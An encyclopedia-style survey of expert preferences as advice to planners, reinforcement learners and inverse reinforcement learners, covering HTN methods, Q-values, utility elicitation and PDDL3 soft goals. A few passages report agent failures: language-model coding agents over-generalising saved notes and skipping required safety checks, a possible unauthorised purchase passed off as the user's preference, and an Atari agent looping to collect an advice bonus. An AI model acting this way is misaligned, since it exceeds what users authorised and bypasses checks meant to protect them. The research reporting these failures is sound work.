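# Expert preferences as advice in automated planning, reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning

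## Background: planning, reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning

In artificial intelligence, an expert preference is a statement by a knowledgeable person that some choices are better than others in a given situation. Programs that plan or learn can take such statements as advice, but most need something more exact, such as a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or action. Few people can write one down, even for a task they know well. *Active Advice Seeking for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Odom and Natarajan, 2016) gives the example of driving, where any driver can tell a machine to stop completely at stop signs, but hardly anyone would say that a complete stop at one particular sign is worth twice as much as a rolling one.

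Researchers have used this kind of advice in automated planning, reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning. A small task from *Guiding Autonomous Agents to Better Behaviors through Human Advice* (Kunapuli, Odom and colleagues, 2013) shows how the three differ. An agent starts in the bottom-left cell of a ten-by-ten grid and can move north, east or north-east to reach its goal, the top-right cell. A planner has the map, the effects of the moves and the goal, and works out a route before the agent moves. A reinforcement learner may have no map, so it tries moves, collects rewards and gradually improves. An inverse reinforcement learner watches somebody else cross the grid and tries to infer that person's goal.

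### Planning and hierarchical task networks

A person can see at a glance that the shortest plan for the grid is nine north-east moves. A program has to search for it among 1,462,563 routes from corner to corner. It does not need to try them all, because the routes share the same 100 cells and it only needs to remember the best way to each cell. This method quickly becomes impractical as the problem grows. Adding twenty doors to the grid, each open or shut, raises the number of possible situations from 100 to about 105 million. *Preference-Guided Planning* (Das, Doppa and colleagues, 2018) points out that even the most basic form of automated planning is PSPACE-complete. It is therefore among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and complexity theorists do not expect any algorithm to be fast on every case.

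Planners therefore rely on human knowledge. Some use a heuristic, an estimate of how far a situation is from the goal. A hierarchical task network (HTN) planner uses knowledge of how to break a large task into smaller ones. In an example from Das and colleagues, the task "Build House" splits into "Build Foundation", "Build Walls" and "Build Roof". "Build Foundation" then splits into digging to a certain depth, laying reinforcement bars and pouring concrete. The planner keeps splitting tasks until only primitive tasks remain, each of which a single action can carry out. The plan is the ordered list of those actions.

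A method is a rule that permits one such split. It specifies the task it applies to, a test of whether it can be used in the current state, and the list of subtasks that replace the task. An HTN problem consists of an initial state, an initial network of tasks, a set of atomic actions (operators) and a set of methods.

Methods narrow the search, but the planner must still choose when several fit the same task. Suppose the builders could also rest the house on driven piles. The planner then has two ways to split "Build Foundation", and a wrong choice may not become apparent until it plans the walls, when it has to back up and try again. With three admissible methods at each of ten such points, there are 59,049 combinations. A builder who knows the ground could settle many of these choices with a sentence of advice.

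The hierarchy also lets the builder choose a level of detail. In an example from Das and colleagues, an expert might say that the base must go deeper than ten feet, which concerns only the digging step. The expert might instead say that the foundation must be a third of the house's height, which concerns the whole foundation task and would apply to other houses too.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a Markov decision process (MDP), a tuple $\langle S, A, T, R, \gamma \rangle$. $S$ is the set of states, here the 100 cells, and $A$ is the set of actions, here the three moves. The transition function $T(s' \mid s,a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. A move north always leads one cell up on dry ground, but might do so only eight times in ten on ice. The reward function $R(s,a)$ is the number the agent receives for taking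 action $a$ in state $s$. Some papers, including Kunapuli and colleagues' paper, define the reward on the state alone. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward that arrives $k$ steps from now by $\gamma^k$.

A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(s,a)$ of choosing each action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from there on, and it obeys the Bellman equation:

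$$V^{\pi}(s)=\sum_a \pi(s,a)\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{\pi}(s')\Big]$$

In words, the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The part in square brackets is the Q-value, written $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, which is the return from taking action $a$ now and following the policy afterwards. Q-values matter for advice because they allow the available actions to be compared. When an expert says one action is better than another, a learner can interpret this as a claim that the preferred action has the higher Q-value.

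Suppose that any move into the goal cell of the grid earns a reward of 1, every other move earns 0, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and moves never fail. Under the best policy the reward arrives on the ninth move, so the value of the start cell and the Q-value of going north-east from it are both $0.9^8$, about 0.43. Going north first makes the trip ten moves long and has a Q-value of about 0.39, which is only 0.04 lower. An expert can recommend going north-east without knowing this difference.

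With $T$ and $R$ in hand, a program can compute all of this without taking a step. A reinforcement learner often has neither and must estimate the Q-values from experience. In Q-learning, a standard algorithm, the agent corrects its estimate after every move:

$$Q(s_t,a_t)\leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\big[r_t+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s_{t+1},a')-Q(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward just received and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. If every estimate starts at zero, the first run that reaches the goal changes only the Q-value of the final move, because every earlier move earned no reward and led to a cell whose estimates were still zero. The next run along the same route also changes the Q-value of the move before it. The reward takes nine runs to affect the estimates at the start, even in a world with only 100 cells where the agent cannot get lost.

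The main practical complaint about reinforcement learning is that it needs a lot of experience. *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2021) adds that exploration can be unsafe, since an agent that learns by trial and error will try some bad actions. Designers can speed up learning with extra rewards for intermediate progress, a technique called reward shaping, but designing those rewards well generally takes expert knowledge. Advice about which actions are better lets experts supply this knowledge without first turning it into numbers.

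A reward function can be hard to specify by hand. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car merging onto a busy motorway. A designer might give +1 for each action that brings the merging car's speed closer to that of the neighbouring car and −1 for each action that does the opposite. This rewards matching speeds but leaves out keeping a safe distance from the car ahead and not cutting in on the car behind. Each consideration added to the reward function requires more tuning to balance it against the others.

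### Inverse reinforcement learning

When good behaviour is easier to demonstrate than to score, a program can try to infer a reward function from demonstrations. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed this as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The input is an MDP without its reward function, plus a set of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. The output is a reward function that best explains those trajectories. The learner can then run ordinary reinforcement learning or planning on the inferred reward to get its own policy. Arora and Doshi describe a well-known application in which researchers inferred a helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights, then used the resulting reward to train a remote-controlled helicopter in advanced manoeuvres.

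A reward can still apply after changes that make a policy wrong, which is the argument for inferring the pilot's reward even though copying the pilot's actions might seem simpler. If the ice on the grid gets worse, the best move in some cells may change, but the pilot still wants to reach the top-right corner.

Explaining behaviour by a reward is difficult, partly because many different rewards fit the same behaviour. A separate problem is that demonstrations can be incomplete or wrong. Someone who always walks the diagonal of the ten-by-ten grid visits ten cells, including the goal, and shows nothing directly about what to do in the other 90. Odom and Natarajan give an example of wrong demonstrations on a smaller grid, where the agent must go from the upper left to the lower right. The demonstrated moves are correct in most cells but mistaken in three neighbouring cells of the bottom row.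 A learner that assumes optimal behaviour will treat those mistakes as evidence about the goal and fit the reward to them. Anyone who looks at the grid can correct this by saying that the agent should go right in those cells.

### The expert and the demonstrator

The person who makes that repair need not be the person who made the mistakes. Papers on inverse reinforcement learning conventionally call the observed agent "the expert", as Arora and Doshi do. This is harmless while demonstrations are the only input, but once somebody also gives advice, "the expert" could mean either the observed agent or the adviser.

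Kunapuli and colleagues distinguish a demonstrator, who provides trajectories, from an expert, who provides advice. Najar and Chetouani make the same distinction by defining advice as whatever a teacher can communicate without carrying out the task. One teacher can fill both roles and still be better at one of them. For example, Kunapuli and colleagues describe a driver who makes errors because of distractions but can give careful advice afterwards, with time to think. They do not assume that the advice is perfect. Their learner weighs it against the demonstrations and can follow the demonstrations where the advice is worse. This requires the program to keep track of which input came from which role, even when the same person provided both.

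### Preference elicitation in decision analysis

The practice of eliciting people's preferences predates all of these programs. It comes from decision analysis, where a consultant helps a client choose among options with uncertain results and conflicting merits. The standard text, *Decisions with multiple objectives* (Keeney and Raiffa, 1993; first published in 1976), is meant to help a confused decision maker "systematically probe his true feelings" before choosing. The result is a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome so that the best option has the highest expected utility.

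*Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) is a first-hand account of such work at Woodward-Clyde Consultants, a group of engineering and environmental consultancies. A planning committee there had scored the firm on twelve attributes in 1972. Keeney and Keshavan Nair, a vice-president at one of the affiliates, reworked the list into a utility function with ten. One attribute was the average level of degrees among the professional staff, with a bachelor's counting 1, a master's 2 and a doctorate 3. The committee had set 2.25 as the ideal. On reexamination this was too high, because if a quarter of the staff had only a bachelor's degree, at least half would need doctorates to reach it. The committee had stated a precise preference without seeing what it implied, and the implication emerged only after further questioning.

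The classic question for measuring utility is the standard gamble. The interviewer assigns the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0, then offers the person a choice between an intermediate outcome for certain and a lottery that yields the best outcome with probability $p$ and the worst with probability $1-p$. The utility of the intermediate outcome is the value of $p$ at which the person is indifferent between the two. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) quotes a typical medical version, in which the patient imagines a pill that cures a chronic condition with probability $p$ and otherwise causes a painless death. People find these questions hard and need training to answer them. Even then, a significant share give inconsistent answers, and the final figure depends on the order in which the interviewer tries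 values of $p$. The paper's test case, a decision about prenatal testing, had more than 70 realistic outcomes, each of which would need its own series of questions.

Their remedy was to learn only as much of the utility function as the decision requires. The program starts with a probability distribution over utility functions, which it can estimate from earlier patients. At each step it asks the question whose answer should most improve the decision, and it stops when the expected loss from acting on the current distribution falls below a threshold.

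That rule looks only one question ahead, and *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) shows why this can fail. Suppose option A is worth 0.6 to the user, and option B is worth 1 if she likes both of two features and 0 otherwise, with an independent 50% chance that she likes each feature. B starts with an expected value of 0.25. A yes to one question raises it to 0.5, which is still below A. No single answer changes the decision, so the rule assigns no value to asking either question. But a program that asks both questions will get two yeses a quarter of the time and choose B, which raises its expected value from 0.60 to $0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.6 = 0.70$.

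Boutilier therefore treated the whole interview as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP whose state the agent must estimate because it cannot observe it directly. The hidden state is the user's utility function. The actions are questions, each with a penalty for the user's trouble, and final decisions, which end the interview. Answers may be wrong with a known probability. A Bellman equation then applies to the program's beliefs much as it applies to cells in the grid. The value of a question is the discounted expected value of the program's beliefs after the answer, minus the penalty for asking. Because utilities vary continuously, the usual exact methods for POMDPs do not apply, so Boutilier had to approximate the solution.

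*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) treats writing an MDP's reward function as a preference elicitation problem and aims to determine the rewards only as precisely as a good policy requires. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) also treats inverse reinforcement learning as preference elicitation, where the program learns what an agent prefers by watching it act, without asking questions.

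The word "preference" means somewhat different things for patients and experts. A patient is the final authority on how much she minds a risk, but an expert who says that north-east is the better move is making a claim about what leads to the goal, which can be false. In Das and colleagues' planner, preferences steer the search towards good plans, and the planner weighs them against its own estimates of cost. Das and colleagues say explicitly that these preferences do not define which plan is best.

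## What a preference statement contains

A preference statement has the form "IF these conditions hold, THEN prefer these options and avoid those." The options can be an agent's moves or a planner's methods for splitting a task. In the simplest case, an expert compares the options at one decision, but experts can also compare states, rewards or whole trajectories.

### Three notations for the same form

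In *Giving Advice about Preferred Actions to Reinforcement Learners Via Knowledge-Based Kernel Regression*, Maclin, Shavlik and colleagues (2005) trained players in BreakAway, a simulated football game in which two attackers try to score against a goalkeeper. The attacker with the ball can shoot, pass or move in one of four directions. One piece of advice is an IF-THEN rule that applies when this attacker is within 15 metres of the centre of the goal and sees an angle of at least 25 degrees between the goal centre and the goalkeeper. The THEN part is "PREFER Shoot TO Pass".

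An earlier version of the method accepted advice about only one action at a time, so the same rule had to end in a number: the Q-value of shooting is at least 1. A goal in BreakAway earns 2 and a missed shot earns 0, so 1 is roughly the value of a shot with an even chance of going in. A coach who is sure that shooting beats passing here may have no opinion about that. In the newer form, the rule becomes

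$$Bx\le d\;\Rightarrow\;Q_p(x)-Q_n(x)\ge\beta$$

Here $x$ lists 13 measurements of the game, mostly distances and angles, and each row of $Bx\le d$ is one condition. The preferred action is $p$, the non-preferred action is $n$, and $\beta$ is the smallest acceptable gap between their Q-values. The statement still includes a number, $\beta$, but setting it to zero is enough to express a preference without specifying its size.

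Kunapuli and colleagues use sets instead of single actions. The IF part of a statement only identifies a state $j$, for which the expert lists preferred actions in $Pref_j$ and avoided actions in $Avoid_j$. In their ten-by-ten grid, where each state is a cell, $Pref_j$ for cells on the diagonal contains north-east and $Avoid_j$ contains north and east.

The sets of preferred and avoided actions must not overlap and neither may be empty, but they need not cover every action. Odom and Natarajan give the example of a car approaching a yellow light. The expert prefers braking and wants the car to avoid accelerating. Turning the wheel goes in neither set, because the driver might be preparing for a right turn.

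In HTN planning the options are methods, and a method only makes sense for a particular task, so the statement needs one more entry. Das and colleagues write it as a tuple:

$$(\wedge f_i,\;\tau_j,\;M^+_{\tau_j},\;M^-_{\tau_j})$$

The first entry is a list of conditions that must all hold, $\tau_j$ is the task, and the last two entries are the preferred and avoided methods for it. One example comes from Blocks World, a standard test problem about stacking blocks. Block F sits on A, A sits on B, and the planner has to clear B. The expert's advice is (Space(Table), Clear(B), {PutOnTable}, {StackOnE}), which means that if the table has room, the planner should clear B by putting blocks on the table rather than stacking them on E. Blocks on the table are quick to build into towers later.

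Assistants built on language models now store users' preferences in much the same way. A sample user profile in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) has 43 entries, each with a "condition" field and an "action" field. For example, when the assistant is giving a final answer, the action is to put the answer before the explanation. The entries have no separate field for options to avoid, so any prohibition has to go in the action field.

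### What the two sets imply

Putting options into two sets makes a strong claim, which is that every preferred option is at least as good as every avoided one. For actions, this means

$$\min_{a\in Pref_j}Q(j,a)\;\ge\;\max_{a'\in Avoid_j}Q(j,a')$$

Every preferred action must be at least as good as every avoided action, but the actions within each set are not ranked. Kunapuli and colleagues use one constraint for each pair of a preferred and an avoided action, so the number of constraints is the product of the set sizes. In BreakAway, Maclin and colleagues extended their shooting advice to prefer shooting over all five other actions, which makes five pairs. Splitting 16 actions into two sets of eight makes 64 pairs. Kunapuli and colleagues consider this growth manageable because they expect experts to advise on only a few states.

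The same two sets can also be read more loosely. *Multi-Preference Optimization* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024) trains language models on accepted and rejected answers to the same question, and requires only that the accepted answers do better as a group. Each answer has a positive strength, and training increases the accepted answers' share of the total. Suppose the accepted answers have strengths 9 and 1 and the rejected ones have 2 and 2. The accepted share is 10/14, or about 71%, even though one accepted answer is weaker than both rejected ones. The pairwise reading would count two violations in four pairs. The group reading tolerates some misplaced answers, which helps when a program has sorted them by a noisy score, but an expert who deliberately put accelerating in the avoided set probably means the stricter, pairwise claim.

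A preference statement gives a program information by ruling out some of the possible rankings of actions. Suppose the car at the yellow light has exactly four actions: brake, accelerate, steer left and steer right. If there are no ties, there are 24 ways to rank them from best to worst before any advice is given.

| Advice | Pairwise constraints | Rankings left | Candidates for best action |
|---|---|---|---|
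| None | 0 | 24 | 4 |
| Brake over accelerate | 1 | 12 | 3 |
| Brake over the other three | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Brake and steer right over accelerate and steer left | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Four actions can be ranked in 24 ways, and braking comes above accelerating in half of them. If braking comes first, the other three actions can follow in six orders. If two actions are preferred to the other two, four rankings remain, because each pair can appear in two orders. In general, a statement with $p$ preferred and $q$ avoided options leaves a fraction $p!\,q!/(p+q)!$ of the rankings.

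Naming the best action is the same as preferring it to all the others. Odom and Natarajan's advice for the three mistaken cells in their small grid has this form, with right preferred to up, down and left, so the two sets carry no more information than the word "right". Preferring two actions to two others rules out more rankings but leaves two candidates for the best action. Naming the best action is more useful to a program that only needs to act, while a learner fitting Q-values to all four actions can use the extra comparisons. Counting rankings also treats every ranking as equally likely and every mistake as equally serious, which is rarely true of driving.

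A better argument for sets is that they fit what experts know. From the top-left corner of an open grid, moving right and moving down may both start a shortest route to the opposite corner. An expert who had to name one best action would wrongly imply that the other is worse. An expert can also be certain that accelerating at a yellow light is a mistake without knowing the best action.

This advantage depends on how the program treats options that the expert did not mention. Golivand, Shindo and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning*, ask only for preferred actions and treat the rest as non-preferred. That saves the expert some work, but if the expert answered "brake" at the yellow light, the program would also treat that answer as advice against steering.

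If unmentioned options stay open, the program needs another basis for choosing among them. The planner of Das and colleagues uses its own cost estimates, and the learner of Kunapuli and colleagues uses demonstrations. A language model may fail to detect that it needs another basis. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that frontier models systematically fail to distinguish cases where a user's stated preferences determine an action from cases where they do not. An agent built on such a model could make a purchase the user never authorised and present it as the user's preference.

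### How widely a statement applies

The IF part can cover a single state, every instance of a task, or anything in between. The planner of Das and colleagues asks the expert about the current state and task, and the expert sets how widely the advice applies by deleting details from the description or replacing named objects with variables. In the Blocks World example, the state description included the positions of A, B and F. The expert kept only the fact that there was space on the table, so the advice also applies to other arrangements of blocks. If the expert deletes every condition, the advice applies to every instance of the task.

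Golivand and colleagues measured what experts add by choosing the conditions under which their advice applies. One of their test problems is Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers. The agent asks for help in a state described by eight facts, seven of which concern the divers or the direction the submarine faces. The expert advises moving up and marks low oxygen as the only fact that matters. If the expert had marked nothing, the advice would apply only in states where all eight facts hold.

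After 300,000 training steps in Seaquest, the agent with marked conditions scored 110 on average and the agent with action advice alone scored 40. In Kangaroo, an Atari game about climbing ladders, the scores were 55 and 51. The agent could ask for advice at most five times in Seaquest and three times in Kangaroo, which may be why it mattered so much that one answer could cover many states. However, the researchers had removed some of the threats from both games, and a fact that is irrelevant in these versions may matter when the agent has to avoid missiles.

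Broad advice can also go wrong. In Kangaroo, the agent has to reach the top level, so Golivand and colleagues gave it the rule "whenever you are on a ladder, go up" before training. The learner applied the rule by raising the Q-value of going up. The agent then began climbing down ladders so that it could climb up them again, and got stuck in a loop. The encoding was partly responsible, because it turned a comparison between actions into something like a bonus that the agent could collect repeatedly. But the rule was also so broad that the bonus was available on every ladder at any time, in a game the agent could already learn without help.

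Odom and Natarajan tested the effect of breadth more directly. Their expert gives one piece of advice for a whole group of states, so larger groups provide more information per answer but are more likely to include states that need different advice. They started with groups in which every state needed the same advice, then moved a growing share of states into the wrong groups. In both domains they tested, the agent reached its goal less often as they misplaced more states. Their simulated expert was always correct about the group as a whole, so the damage came from applying good advice to states it didn't suit.

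Language-model agents that write their own notes often omit the IF part. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) gives a small formal example in which acting without checking is right in one context, $c_0$, and harmful in all others. An agent that follows the note $(\text{act}, c_0)$ exactly does no harm, but if the note omits the condition, the agent does harm whenever it is outside $c_0$, which could be most of the time.

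In one set of experiments, users told coding agents to stop asking for confirmation during minor chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. The agents saved these instructions as notes for later sessions, and a model judge rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the instruction. With such notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped a required check in 66% to 81% of episodes across sets of simulated high-stakes tasks, compared with less than 1% without them. Replacing the note with the raw transcript helped, but an agent may fail to follow a preference's condition even when it has an accurate record of it. Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 still acted unsafely in 10% to 60% of episodes with the transcript.

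Current tests give developers little reason to build agents that recognize when a preference doesn't apply. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, points out that benchmarks for stored preferences score stronger adherence as better. None of them rewards an agent for correctly declining to apply a preference outside its scope.

### Defining a goal and guiding action towards it

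Two statements with the same conditions and sets can have different purposes. In *HTN Planning with Preferences* (Sohrabi, Baier and McIlraith, 2009), a traveller can state a preference for going by rail when the origin is close to the destination. This preference has a condition, a task (arranging transport) and a preferred method. It would fit the tuple of Das and colleagues if it also had an avoided method, such as flying.

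For Sohrabi and colleagues, the preference helps define what a good plan is. Their planner looks for a plan to which no other plan is preferred, so if the preference is to take the train between nearby cities, flying counts against a plan even if it takes fewer steps. Das and colleagues' planner would use the same preference to decide which method to try first. If that planner is looking for the shortest plan and flying takes fewer steps, the preference for the train is bad advice.

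*Beyond Classical Planning* (Baier, Fritz and colleagues, 2008) uses one language for control knowledge and another for preferences. For a trip, the control knowledge is a script in which the planner chooses a flight and a payment method, books the flight, then books a hotel. The script cuts down a search over tens of thousands of possible actions on the web. Many valid itineraries remain, and the traveller's preferences about airlines or departure times determine which are better. *Planning with Preferences* (Baier and McIlraith, 2008) reviews other languages for expressing preferences over plans.

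Two languages can express the same content. Baier and colleagues include booking the flight before the hotel in their script, but also give it as an example of something a traveller might prefer. Someone has to decide whether this order is convenient for the search or something the traveller cares about.

Advice can help a learner reach a goal or be part of the goal itself, and the difference matters most when advice conflicts with experience. In BreakAway the rewards define the goal, and the advice only helps the players reach it. Maclin and colleagues therefore reduce the penalty for ignoring advice as training goes on, since the players may discover positions where passing works better than shooting. They multiply the penalty by $e^{-g/2500}$ after $g$ games, so it falls to 37% of its initial size after 2,500 games and to almost nothing after 25,000. A traveller's dislike of flying should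 not be faded out in this way, because no number of successful flights would show that the planner was right to ignore it.

The distinction between preferences about actions and preferences about goals is less clear in inverse reinforcement learning, because the learner does not know the reward. When an expert prefers braking to accelerating at a yellow light, the learner uses that preference about actions as evidence about the goal.

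The IF-THEN form itself has no place for the expert's reason. An expert may recommend the train for short trips because they believe it is faster, in which case a planner with a timetable can safely overrule the advice. If they recommend it because the passenger hates airports, the timetable is irrelevant.

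## Preferences that rank finished plans

In preference-based planning, the user supplies goals that every plan must reach and preferences that rank the plans that reach them. A traveller's dislike of airports, for example, can influence which plan is chosen only if it affects how the planner scores plans. Many preferences concern what happens during the plan as well as how it ends.

### Weighted penalties in PDDL3

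Most planners read problems written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the standard language of the International Planning Competition. Before 2006, users could ask for plans that were short, were fast or used little of a resource such as fuel, but they had no direct way to state softer preferences. Gerevini and Long's *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* describes the version of the language used in the 2006 competition. This version allows soft goals, which a plan can miss and still be valid.

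PDDL3 also allows conditions on the whole sequence of states that a plan passes through. With the operator *always*, a user can require that nothing ever sits on top of a fragile block. *Sometime* requires a condition to hold at least once, and *always-within* sets a deadline, for example that whenever a rover has less than 5 units of energy, it reaches a charger within 10 time units. Each condition can be compulsory or soft. The user gives each soft condition a weight that determines the penalty for violating it, and the planner looks for the plan with the lowest total penalty. The user can also include other quantities, such as fuel use, in that total.

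In a simplified version of an example from Gerevini and Long, a truck must deliver a package to London. The user would also like the truck to stay clean throughout, with a weight of 10, and a second package to end up in Paris, with a weight of 5. One plan delivers both packages but takes a muddy road, so its penalty is 10. Another keeps the truck clean but leaves the Paris package behind, so its penalty is 5 and it ranks higher. These weights make a dirty truck twice as bad as an undelivered Paris package, and a user who finds that absurd has to change them.

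The wording of a preference also affects the score. Suppose a plan takes ten tourists around France, but four of them never visit Paris. The plan has one violation if the user states a single preference that all the tourists visit Paris, but four if the user states a separate preference for each tourist.

One of the competition's test problems shows how weights can have unintended effects. Trucks buy goods at markets and take them to a depot, and the user wants to store as much as possible of each type, on a scale from 0 to 4. Gerevini and Long express this with three soft goals weighted 12, 10 and 8. Storing nothing violates all three, for a penalty of 30, while levels 1 to 4 have penalties of 12, 10, 8 and 0. Reaching level 1 therefore reduces the penalty by 18, levels 2 and 3 reduce it by a further 2 each, and level 4 by another 8. The user's wish to store as much as possible does not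 justify these differences. Someone who sets such weights may, like the committee at Woodward-Clyde, state a precise preference without seeing what it implies.

Gerevini and Long acknowledge that weights can be hard to choose. If a condition should always take priority over speed, its weight has to exceed any possible duration, which the user may not know. Their workaround replaces the duration $t$ with $1-1/t$, which stays below 1 however long the plan takes. Lower scores are better, so if the condition has a weight of 1, a 1,000-hour plan that meets it (0.999) beats a one-hour plan that violates it (1).

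### Tracking a preference during the search

A heuristic that estimates the distance from a state to the goal does not work directly for a preference about the order of events, because plans that order events differently can reach the same state. In *Planning with Temporally Extended Preferences by Heuristic Search*, Baier, Hussell and colleagues (2006) described HPlan-P, their entry in the 2006 competition. It solved this problem by translating each preference about the course of a plan into a finite automaton, which has a small number of states and moves between them as the plan unfolds.

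An automaton with three states can represent a traveller's preference for booking a flight before a hotel. It starts in *waiting* and moves to *satisfied* if the plan books the flight first, or to *failed* if the plan books the hotel first. It then stays in that state. A plan that never books a flight cannot reach *satisfied*, so it also violates the preference.

The translation adds the automaton's states to the planning problem as new facts, which are updated after every action. It also adds an accepting predicate, which is true only when the automaton is in *satisfied*. The preference about order then becomes a soft goal that the accepting predicate be true in the final state. The planner can estimate the distance to this goal as it would for any other. From *waiting*, booking the flight reaches the goal in one action.

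The planner can also use the automaton to discard partial plans early. It scores each partial plan optimistically, assuming the finished plan will satisfy every preference whose automaton can still reach an accepting state. No path leads out of *failed*, so the penalty applies as soon as the automaton enters that state. If the penalty is 10 and the planner already has a complete plan that scores 8, it can drop any partial plan that books the hotel first.

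When a preference applies separately to each of ten tourists, Baier and colleagues build one automaton and record its state for each tourist, rather than building ten automata.

### Ranking alternatives without weights

*Specifying and computing preferred plans* (Bienvenu, Fritz and McIlraith, 2011) presents a language in which users rank alternatives. In its example, Claire is tired and hungry and wants to end up at home and fed. She prefers spaghetti to pizza, and pizza to crêpes. To save effort, she ranks getting a takeaway first, cooking without leaving the house second, going to a restaurant third, and cooking after a trip to the shop last. Each alternative has a value from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). A plan receives the value of the highest-ranked alternative it satisfies, or 1 if it satisfies none.

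| Plan | Food | Effort | Worse of the two | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook crêpes at home | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Go shopping, then cook spaghetti | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Eat spaghetti at a restaurant | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Order pizza | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Claire can combine the two preferences in several ways. Pizza ranks higher if she judges each plan by its worse value or by the sum of its two values. The restaurant ranks higher if she compares the plans on food first and uses effort only to break ties.

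Claire could use labels such as "good", "indifferent" and "bad" instead of numbers with every rule except the sum, because the other rules depend only on the order of the values. Under the sum, the crêpes and the restaurant tie at 0.7, but the restaurant would win if its effort value were 0.65 and lose if it were 0.75. If Claire judges by the worse value, the crêpes win in all three cases.

Bienvenu and colleagues say that qualitative preferences are "much easier to elicit" than quantitative ones. Baier and colleagues made a similar claim in their 2008 paper on travel scripts. Neither paper tests this claim. Bienvenu and colleagues report that people who used or reviewed their work liked its rules for combining preferences, but acknowledge that they did not do a usability study.

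The claim is plausible, since people struggle with standard gambles and the designers of PDDL3 admit that weights can be hard to set, but labels may be difficult too. To judge plans by their worse value, Claire has to put food and effort on a common scale and decide, for example, whether settling for pizza is worse than having to cook at home. She also has to choose a rule for combining her preferences. In this case the rule determines whether pizza or the restaurant ranks higher, and she may not realise she has to choose one until she sees the plans.

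### Preferences over HTN methods

PDDL3 can describe the states that a plan passes through, but not the actions or methods that produce them. *On Planning with Preferences in HTN* (Sohrabi and McIlraith, 2008) added terms for these to the qualitative language. In one of its examples, a user prefers going by car to flying, and the two methods have values of 0 and 0.4, where lower is better. This preference resembles a statement for PGPlanner, the planner of Das and colleagues, that names one preferred and one avoided method, but it ranks finished plans.

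Sohrabi and colleagues extended PDDL3 in a similar way, with terms for an action occurring and for a task or method starting or ending. A user can ask never to pay by MasterCard, or to finish arranging transport before starting on accommodation. They kept preferences separate from the methods because the best choice often depends on the larger task. A traveller might want to pay for a rental car with American Express, which offers free collision cover, and for a flight with a card that earns travel points. Keeping preferences separate also lets users with different tastes share the same methods.

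Their planner, HTNPlan-P, first turns all these preferences into soft goals about the final state. It adds marker actions to record when each relevant task starts and ends, then builds automata as HPlan-P does. It then searches by branch and bound, keeping a list of partial plans together with the tasks that each still has to break down:

1. Take the most promising partial plan from the list.
2. Calculate its optimistic score, and discard it if this is no better than the score of the best complete plan so far.
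3. If no tasks remain, output the plan and record its score as the new best.
4. Otherwise, break the plan down further in every permitted way and add the results to the list.

The user gets one plan early and better ones as the search continues. In the experiments, the last plan improved on the first by an average of 8% to 72%, depending on the type of problem. If the search runs until its list of options is empty, the last plan is optimal, provided that the score depends only on violations and plan length and never improves when either increases.

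HTNPlan-P treats the partial plan it has developed furthest as the most promising. To break ties, it can try every way of decomposing the remaining tasks to a fixed depth, complete each result in the first way it finds, and take the best score.

Sohrabi and colleagues compared HTNPlan-P with HPlan-P and SGPlan5, the top performers in the preference tracks of the 2006 competition. They took the rovers and trucks problems from the competition and created the travel problems themselves. Each planner had a 60-minute limit. The table shows how often each planner found the best plan or tied for it.

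| Problems | HTNPlan-P with lookahead | HTNPlan-P without lookahead | SGPlan5 | HPlan-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel (41) | 37 | 3 | 1 | 17 |
| Rovers (20) | 19 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Trucks (20) | 15 | 6 | 11 | 2 |

With lookahead, HTNPlan-P matched or beat the other planners on 71 of 81 problems. HPlan-P solved only 11 of the rovers problems and 4 of the trucks problems, while the other planners solved every problem.

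It is unclear how much of this advantage came from the search, because HTNPlan-P also had a task hierarchy for each type of problem, which gave it human knowledge about how to do the tasks. Sohrabi and colleagues wrote the trucks hierarchy themselves. The comparison also provides little evidence about preferences over methods. The researchers tested the new terms on 18 travel problems, but only by comparing HTNPlan-P with and without lookahead, and the scores differed by 5% on average. A program, rather than real travellers, generated the preferences for the 41 travel problems, including 134 for one problem.

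### Learning preferences from past plans

Few users would want to write 134 preferences by hand. Li, Kambhampati and Yoon (2009), in *Learning Probabilistic Hierarchical Task Networks to Capture User Preferences*, infer preferences from plans a user has already produced. They assume that users prefer the plans they choose more often, and they give each method a probability. If someone takes the train 80% of the time and the bus 20%, the two methods of travelling have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2.

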